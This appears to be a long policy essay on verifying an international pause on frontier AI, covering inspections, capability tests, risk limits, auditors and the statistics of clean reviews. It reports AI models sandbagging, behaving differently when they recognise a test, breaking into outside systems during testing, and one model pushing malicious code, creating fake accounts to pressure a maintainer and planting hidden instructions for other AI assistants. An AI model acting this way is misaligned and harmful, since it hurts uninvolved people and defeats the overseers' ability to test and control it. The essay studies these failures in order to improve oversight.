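At the most basic level, a review body could check whether everyone kept to the restriction. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-H100 limit into a declared facility and to send the technical body a register of the chips, with their locations, types, serial numbers and connections. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days, so a review after two years could draw on the original and at least six updates. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

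Inspectors can test a chip register by sampling. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Sampling the register can't detect unlisted chips, though, and a government that meant to cheat would leave some off.

Unlisted chips are easier to find when many are in one place. Clusters of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need about four months to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors who found nothing could therefore be fairly confident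 that nobody had secretly trained a very large model, but much less confident that nobody had broken the limit.

New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count AI chips as they left the factory and compare the total with the registers. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

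A chip's location does not show what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of possible checks, says a data centre's power draw may be enough to tell AI development from ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that power readings are harder to interpret when a building mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with other kinds. It rates a simpler measure, joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than two years.

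Under the MIRI draft, operators would also declare each job, and the technical body would rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could restrict the cabling between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow cables could serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. Controls built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect that making them resistant to tampering by a government would take two to five years. The first review would therefore depend largely on human inspectors and cameras. If the technical body could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

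All of this assumes that training needs many specialised chips in one place. If developers learned to train powerful models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices, most of the chip-based checks would stop working. This is one reason the draft restricts research on decentralised training.

Research restrictions are the hardest part of compliance to verify because new ideas can be developed without a data centre. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at around 5,000, so ten interviewers who each did two interviews a day could see them all in a working year. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with a new approach and ordinary computers could easily escape notice, so interviews can't rule out prohibited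 research by people they don't cover.

The draft allows a challenge inspection when somebody suspects a violation. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because its members cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which can begin with 12 hours' notice (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

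Inspectors have often learned about violations from informants. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, which could be more useful than a few extra inspections.

### Capability

A review body would also need access to the newest models, including unreleased ones, to test what they can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A test tied to release could miss a model that a company uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that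 audits also cover internal use.

To compare models over several years, reviewers need a scale that remains usable when new tests replace old ones. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The index appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind Plan A.

Indices of this type borrow a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. The expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%. Reviewers can then compare a 2027 model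 with a 2029 model even if the two have no benchmark in common.

Two models with the same score on a single index might differ greatly in the abilities that matter most, such as designing pathogens. The AI Futures Project suggests concentrating the index on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies cannot prepare for them. Reviewers would also need to retest old models, because a score reflects only what the testers managed to get a model to do, and better prompting can greatly improve that without any change to the model.

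If high scores lead to tighter limits, companies will have a reason to keep their scores down. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and a model might also do it on its own. One check is to train the model briefly on the tested skill and then repeat the test. A sudden improvement may mean the model was hiding the skill, since a model that lacks it should improve gradually. AI auditors could also read the company's research records for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would probably work. But the second requires access to internal records, which most outside testers don't have, and both are harder to use on models that recognise when they are being tested.

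### Whether a particular model is safe

A dangerous ability does not settle the matter, because good safeguards may keep people from using it. A developer can argue this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three usual kinds of argument:

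- The model is unable to do the dangerous thing.
- The model might be able to, but the controls around it would prevent harm.
- The model is unlikely to attempt it.

Reviewers could check an inability argument by testing the model's capabilities, and a control argument by attacking the safeguards. Suppose a company claims that its model could not copy itself out of a data centre because the model takes up a terabyte and the network lets out at most a gigabyte a day. Copying it would then take about 1,000 days, and a reviewer could check the limit by trying to exceed it. The argument would not cover an employee who walked out with a hard drive, and it would fail if an engineer later raised the limit. An argument about what a model is likely to attempt is much harder to check, because reviewers would have to predict the model's behaviour in situations they have not tested.

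The reviewers would also need to know how much risk is acceptable, and they would probably have to define this themselves because company policies offer little help. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the level of risk they would tolerate, often using words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents.

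In adversarial testing, experts or other AI systems try to get past a model's safeguards. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret because the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and access. Two weeks with the public version of a product is a far weaker test than three months with the model's parameters and the developer's help, so a useful report would list the hours spent and the tools available.

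Incident records show how systems behave outside planned tests, but reviewers would have to agree on what counts as an incident. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

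In the summer of 2026, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then found and exploited a weakness in another company's service. In that account, nobody stole the model's parameters, there was no catastrophe, and the model did not deceive Meta, so whether the case qualifies as a reportable incident depends on what "loss of control" means. One company might report such an event and another might not, and the more careful company would then appear more dangerous. Reviewers would learn more from descriptions of the incidents, and from how many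 hours the models had been running, than from the number of incidents reported.

### One number for the risk

The AI Futures Project proposes combining evidence of this kind into an overall risk estimate. Governments would require several outside groups to assess each frontier company, with roughly the access an employee has. Each group would estimate the chance that the company's operations would lead to an irreversible AI takeover in a stated future period. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a legal limit. The estimates have to cover future risk because nobody could correct the rules after a takeover.

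Averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever is most worried. Suppose five equally weighted assessors put the risk for the next month at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%. The average is 2% and the median is 0.5%, so under a limit of 1% the company would fail on the average and pass on the median. Failing the company may be right if the fifth assessor has found something the others missed. But averaging also gives companies a strong reason to lobby over who sits on the panel.

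The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with a figure of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of takeover on the way. Under the proposed rules, that chance might fall to around 40%. The project's post does not show how it gets from these estimates to 1% a month, and the figure's footnote only discusses how to define a takeover, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

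Probabilities do not add up neatly over time, so the first step is to convert the total into a cumulative hazard, which does:

−ln(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.51

Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51 ÷ 54 is about 0.95% a month for each company. The same calculation for the 75% risk at full speed gives about 2.6% a month. The inputs are only examples, and the project describes them as highly uncertain.

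The 18-month figure assumes development at full speed, but the limit is meant to slow it down. The project thinks the United States acting alone could delay development by at most about a year. With that extra year, the three companies, each running a 1% monthly risk, would reach a total of about 60% over 30 months, well above the intended 40%. To stay at 40%, the limit would have to be about 0.57% a month. Adding companies would also raise the total, to 66% for six companies at 1% a month over 18 months. A regulator would do better to set a budget for the total risk and divide it among the companies, adjusting each share as the number of companies or the expected duration changed.

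Even 0.57% is an extremely high risk to permit. The AI Futures Project compares its 1% with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Spread over a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 per hour for each company, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The failure here would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The project accepts that 1% is enormously high, but argues that keeping the risk even that low might be very hard while AI is changing so quickly.

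The assessors would have to agree on what counts as a takeover before estimating anything. Definitions could range from a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. If each assessor used a different definition, the average of their estimates would be meaningless.

Nobody can check assessors' accuracy by waiting for takeovers, but assessors could build a partial record by forecasting events that happen sooner, such as whether testers will defeat a certain safeguard by March or how far the capability index will rise in six months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already publishes an outside assessment of risks at several companies, but does not assign probabilities to those risks.

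### Readiness outside the companies

Finke's preparedness condition requires reviewers to assess how well society could cope with advanced AI. They would need information from hospitals, banks, power companies, unemployment offices and armies, most of which an AI regulator would not oversee.

A review body could test some safeguards directly. A government could order a data centre to shut down in an unannounced drill and time how long it takes. It could also have its own hackers try to steal a model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from secure against foreign governments, which matters because a thief could get a frontier model without training one. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials, which authorised users could test by calling to see whether someone answers. To check defences against biological attacks, reviewers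 could place test orders for dangerous DNA sequences and count how many suppliers refuse.

Jobs and political power are harder to assess. Reviewers could measure how quickly an unemployment office would pay three times its usual number of claims, but they would learn little about whether people could find new work. They could also check that a court or legislature has the legal power to stop a government from misusing AI, but they would not learn whether that body would dare to use its power.

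Opinion polls are cheap, but their results depend heavily on the wording. People might oppose "ending the safety limits on AI" and support "letting hospitals use better AI", even though a single decision could do both. Asking the same questions every six months would at least show which way opinion was moving.

Any readiness score would combine things that have no common unit. It would also describe how well people cope with existing AI systems, although the decision is about the next ones. And a well-prepared country could still be harmed by a failure in an unprepared neighbour.

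### Who would do the reviewing

Treaty bodies have the strongest claim to enter foreign facilities, but they depend on the governments they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports suspected nuclear violations to a board of 35 countries, 13 of which have reserved seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one verification proposal over concerns about proprietary information.

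MIRI's draft agreement would create a technical body with inspectors, but the United States and China could together dismiss its director-general. Both countries would receive all the raw information and would probably trust their own analysts more than the body. Other members would have to rely mostly on reports and summaries, although the director-general could publish details of model tests after deciding that this might reduce the chance of human extinction. A parliament in a third country might therefore have to vote on an extension without seeing much of the evidence.

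Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can hire staff with security clearances and compare models from several companies. The main problem in the United States at the moment is secrecy. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, created without explicit authority from Congress. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because companies could otherwise train their models on them, but if the standards are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test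 or an easy one.

Private auditors are about to become more common. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December, the White House announced deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

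The auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "Police yourselves" in its summary, which seems fair so far. Illinois will at least legally require annual audits from 2028, so a review in late 2029 might be able to draw on two rounds.

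Audits vary widely in how much work they involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. External auditors will often have little internal work to build on, because seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

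A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors and finds it difficult to design an institution that could resist. It also worries that a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it dislikes, since bias in their judgments would be hard to prove. A regulator could reduce companies' influence by assigning auditors, paying them from a common levy and publishing the reasons for any dismissal. Protecting assessors from the government would probably require fixed terms and a right to publish.

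A shortage of qualified staff may limit a review body more than anything else. The people best able to judge a frontier training run mostly work for the companies under review, or hope to. Small audit firms can't match those companies' salaries, and a ban on moving between auditors and companies would leave even fewer candidates. AI systems could read some of the material, and a company might accept them more readily than human reviewers because it could wipe their memory afterwards. But if the auditing system came from the company under audit or a close competitor, reviewers would need to audit that system too.

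In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military uses of AI. The panel has no right to inspect a data centre or test an unreleased model. It could help countries without their own institutes to interpret published findings, but it would be in much the same position as the fracking geologists on anything that companies keep secret.

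### An agenda for a two-year review

Suppose a restriction modelled on the MIRI draft took effect on 1 January 2028, and governments had to decide by the end of 2029 whether to change it. The review body's agenda might look like this, with the numbers chosen only as examples:

| Question | Main evidence | Can reviewers answer yes or no? |
|---|---|---|
| Did every country file its chip registers on time? | Technical body's records | Yes |
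| Did a random check of 300 chips in each country match the register? | Site visits | Yes |
| Did inspectors enter every requested site within 24 hours? | Inspection logs | Yes |
| Did any declared training run exceed the cap? | Operators' records and reruns | Mostly |
| Does anyone have a large hidden cluster? | Satellites, power data, factory counts, whistleblowers | Only if they find one |
| Has anyone carried out prohibited research? | Interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers | Only if they find some |
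| Can any model do a named dangerous task? | Tests before and after extra training | Only if one succeeds |
| Did testers defeat a named safeguard within 500 hours? | Adversarial testing | Yes |
| Would today's safeguards hold for a much more capable model? | Safety cases and research | No, this is a judgment |
| Is the assessors' average risk estimate below the limit? | Outside assessors | Yes, but the estimates are opinions |
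| Can operators shut down every frontier cluster within an hour? | Unannounced drills | Yes |
| Could society absorb the likely effects on jobs and power? | Stress tests, polls, expert advice | No, this is a judgment |

Adding up the results would be a mistake because most of the clear answers concern procedures. A country could get "yes" for its registers, chip checks and drills while hiding the only cluster that mattered. Some answers should also count for much more than others. If a government kept inspectors out of a site, for example, the reviewers would have less reason to believits other answers.

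The body should publish the questions and pass marks in early 2028, before anyone knows the results. The first chip registers would be due by 30 April. Reviewers could run baseline tests and drills in the second half of that year and repeat them in mid-2029 with the same methods, adding new tests where models had become too capable for the old ones. Companies would see the draft findings in September 2029 and could correct factual errors or ask for trade secrets to be removed, but could not negotiate the conclusions. The body would publish the findings in October, together with any dissenting opinions, leaving governments about two months to decide.

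## Whether review can show that safety is achievable

If the review body reports in October 2029 that no test on its agenda found a problem, the results would help governments somewhat in judging whether the tested models are safe. They may help very little in judging whether anyone can build much more advanced AI safely, and whether a pause should end depends on that second question.

### Two claims that need different evidence

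To say that a system is safe is to make a claim about everything it will do in every situation it meets. One serious failure disproves the claim, but passing tests cannot prove it, however many there are, because the system might still fail in a situation nobody tested.

"Safety is achievable" means that at least one method works. A single success would establish this if people understood it well enough to repeat it, but years of failure would not refute it, because someone could still find a working method later.

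A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act mostly concerns particular systems, whereas Scher and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute would make lifting a ban depend on whether safety is achievable. Reviewers could therefore test existing models well for two years and still learn little that would help a government decide whether to lift a ban.

If a cap stays until somebody shows that safety is achievable, it will stay as long as research keeps failing, even if the research fails because nobody funded it properly. The opposite rule, which ends the cap unless somebody shows that safety is impossible, will end it because nobody can show that safety is impossible.

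In practice, a success would also be hard to recognise. To know that a method had produced a safe system, researchers would need good evidence about that system, which would again mean proving a claim about everything it will do. The success therefore has to be well understood. If a model has behaved well for a year and nobody can explain why, it might be safe, or it might not yet have encountered the situation in which it fails.

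### How much a clean review is worth

No review can prove that a system is safe, but some reviews should change people's minds much more than others. A clean result is strong evidence only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the system is safe, divided by the probability of the same result if it is unsafe. Multiplying the odds someone gave before the review by this ratio gives the odds they should give afterwards:

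odds after = odds before × P(result if safe) ÷ P(result if unsafe)

Suppose a review passes safe systems 95% of the time and unsafe systems 60% of the time, so its false-pass rate is 60%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. If someone thought a system had a 50% chance of being safe, a pass would move their odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 61%.

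Ten clean reviews of this quality would be very strong evidence if their errors were independent, because the ratios would multiply to about 99 and raise the probability to 99%. But if all ten share the same error, perhaps because they use the same test questions, the last nine add nothing and the probability stays at 61%. A single review with a false-pass rate of 5% would raise the probability to 95%.

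| Evidence | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean review, 60% false-pass rate | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| Ten such reviews with the same error | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| Ten such reviews with independent errors | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| One clean review, 5% false-pass rate | 68% | 95% | 99.4% |

For a treaty, evidence is decisive if it brings people who started far apart to the same conclusion. A review can raise a sceptic's confidence that a system is safe from 10% to 95% only if safe systems are at least 171 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones. If safe systems pass 95% of the time, no more than about one in 180 unsafe systems can pass.

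A government that funds a weak review should expect to learn much more from a failure than from a pass. In the same example, a safe system fails the review 5% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, so a failure cuts the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 11%.

Real reviews are only partly independent, and even a small shared blind spot can undo most of the benefit of repeating them. If 5% of unsafe systems had a fault that every review misses, while the overall false-pass rate of each review was still 60%, ten clean reviews would support a probability of about 92% instead of 99%.

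### What zero failures can show

Testers often report that a model failed none of their trials. By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in *n* independent, representative trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This bound is the failure rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of no failures, and solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By the same arithmetic, England's fracking reviewers would have needed 300 trouble-free wells to show a rate of trouble below 1%.

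For AI, the number of trials required quickly becomes impractical. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers could say that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If people gave it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 10,000 times. That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but not for giving someone help with a pathogen. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion tasks, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

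Much also depends on whether the tests are independent and representative. As Finke recounts, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested a system by giving well-motivated people a fixed amount of time to extract harmful answers. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, though many had succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people found strategies that worked on all ten within five days. The 3,000 hours were evidence about those testers, but the testers were not representative of the public, which included people with better ideas.

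Anthropic had a similar experience when it reviewed its own records. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

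The second search found all four known cases. This was a sensible check, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding those four. The result makes it less likely that many incidents remain undiscovered, but there could still be a few.

### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the trials are then no longer representative and adding more doesn't help.

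Anthropic ran into this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, then looked for the pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model recognised a test. They partly suppressed this pattern by subtracting it while the model ran, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) concludes that the original tests had been measuring test recognition instead of alignment.

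The experiment shows that the 0% was a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, though the 8% is not a reliable estimate either. The true rate might be higher because the suppression was only partial, but interfering with a model's internal activity could also produce behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

Unsafe models that recognise a review can raise its false-pass rate by behaving well until it is over. Suppose a review would otherwise clear only 5% of unsafe models, but half of all unsafe models recognise it and behave well. The false-pass rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%. A clean result raises a 50% belief that a model is safe to 64% instead of 95%, so an excellent review becomes almost as weak as the mediocre one in the earlier example.

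A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and the researchers train both to make the reconstruction accurate. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had taken the situation for a test but had not said so in its written reasoning, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have missed them.

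Reviewers could respond by making tests more realistic or by replacing them with records of ordinary work. More realistic tests have their own danger, as the UK AI Security Institute discovered in July 2026.

### What investigators learned from the July test

UK AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. A model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched some safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Some of the models had been acting against real people and organisations.

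In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

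One such attempt was enough to refute the claim that Mythos 5 would stay within the limits of its task, but explaining the attempt took much longer. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October, after agreeing terms that let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts.

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. An obvious explanation was that it had made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let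 the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An honest mistake does not explain this well, because the model could state the correct answer but did not act on it.

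The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake in about 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks.

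Eight models were run through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
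| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These results show fairly firmly that the behaviour was not a freak event, but they do not show that the newer Anthropic models are safer. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test recognition explains it.

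Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, three at each of 100 scenarios, but this is limited evidence that safety is achievable, even for this one danger. If all the runs were independent, the rule of three would put its attack rate below 1%. If repeated attempts at a scenario always turned out the same way, there were effectively only 100 trials and the limit would be 3%. Both figures assume that the model would act the same way outside a test, and nobody knows whether it would. Nobody can yet explain why it behaved well either, so other developers could not be sure of repeating the result.

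Tests of GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate how often it would attack real targets. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. But in July, Mythos 5 attacked real people it had called simulated. In internal use at OpenAI, models have also mistaken about 0.76% of real tasks for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

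The investigation has other limits. All its scenarios were about cybersecurity, so its findings might not apply to other areas, such as biology or financial fraud. The researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, with no sure way to verify it. They also lacked the training details needed to test their theory about the cause. Finally, they used Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios and classify the results. That was probably the only practical way to process thousands of long transcripts, but it could introduce a shared error if Claude models tend to overlook the same things.

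In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says it had described both problems in documents published with earlier models, but those findings did not prevent the incidents. Even an accurate review can do little good if nobody works out what a known fault could lead to in a new setting.

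### From weaker models to stronger ones

To advise on ending a pause, reviewers have to assume that what they learn from existing systems will hold for stronger ones.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 attempted no deliveries in 500 runs, which under the rule of three would suggest a rate below about 0.6%. Two models later, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs. Even if Astra's awareness of the simulation inflated that figure considerably, an estimate extrapolated from GPT-5.5 would have been far too low.

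When GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying it out, and seldom that the attack would be wrong. Its clean record was partly due to its limited ability to attack. The reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Reviewers who only counted attacks would have put GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in the same category, although there was much more reason to worry about a stronger version of GPT-5.5 than a stronger version of Opus 5.5.

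The trend can also reverse. Among the Anthropic models, attempted deliveries rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero for the later models. A reviewer extrapolating from the first two figures would have expected a further rise. Whatever caused the drop, greater capability does not automatically lead to more attacks, so evidence about training methods may be a better guide to the next generation than a trend in the results.

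Greater capability could also make the reviewers' methods less reliable. In the summer's incidents, models justified harmful actions as harmless, and Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading one model's reasoning would probably not have raised an alarm. A more capable model could presumably produce better justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that this would make future models harder to monitor.

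Reviewers would face an even larger gap for loss of control, because they can study only partial failures in weaker models. The best they can do is look for a theory of why models fail that keeps making correct predictions as models get stronger.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's parameters and work out what it would do, they would not have to infer so much from its behaviour. Finke sketches a relaxation condition based on this idea. A developer would have to produce a model above some level of capability whose outputs researchers could explain completely, using a full list of the model's concepts. Such a model would be about as close as possible to a well-understood success.

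The field has been moving away from this goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress more directly, as Nanda and colleagues explain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team, which had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for unstated bad intentions.

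Lindsey reports progress on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but his team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. He also expects outputs and written reasoning to become a worse guide to what models are thinking, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

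Reviewers may therefore depend more on internal evidence while it is still fairly unreliable. Text from a tool like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is easy to read, which is useful but also risky, because they trained the tool to reconstruct internal activity and did not directly reward true explanations. They checked their main findings with other methods, and a review body would have to do the same.

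Evidence from inside a model is already good at exposing some false assurances. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, and then show that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had unlearned material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A review based only on questions and answers would have passed those models, even though someone might later have recovered the knowledge.

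### How to make a review more informative

Almost every result in the worked example depends on the false-pass rate, but most reviews never measure it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately training faults into models and checking how often reviewers who don't know about the faults miss them.

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AI Safety at the Frontier* recounts that three of the four teams investigating the model had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. This was strong evidence that access matters, but much weaker evidence about how often well-equipped reviewers succeed. The three successful teams all examined the same model, and even if their successes had been independent, they would be compatible with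 a false-pass rate as high as 63%.

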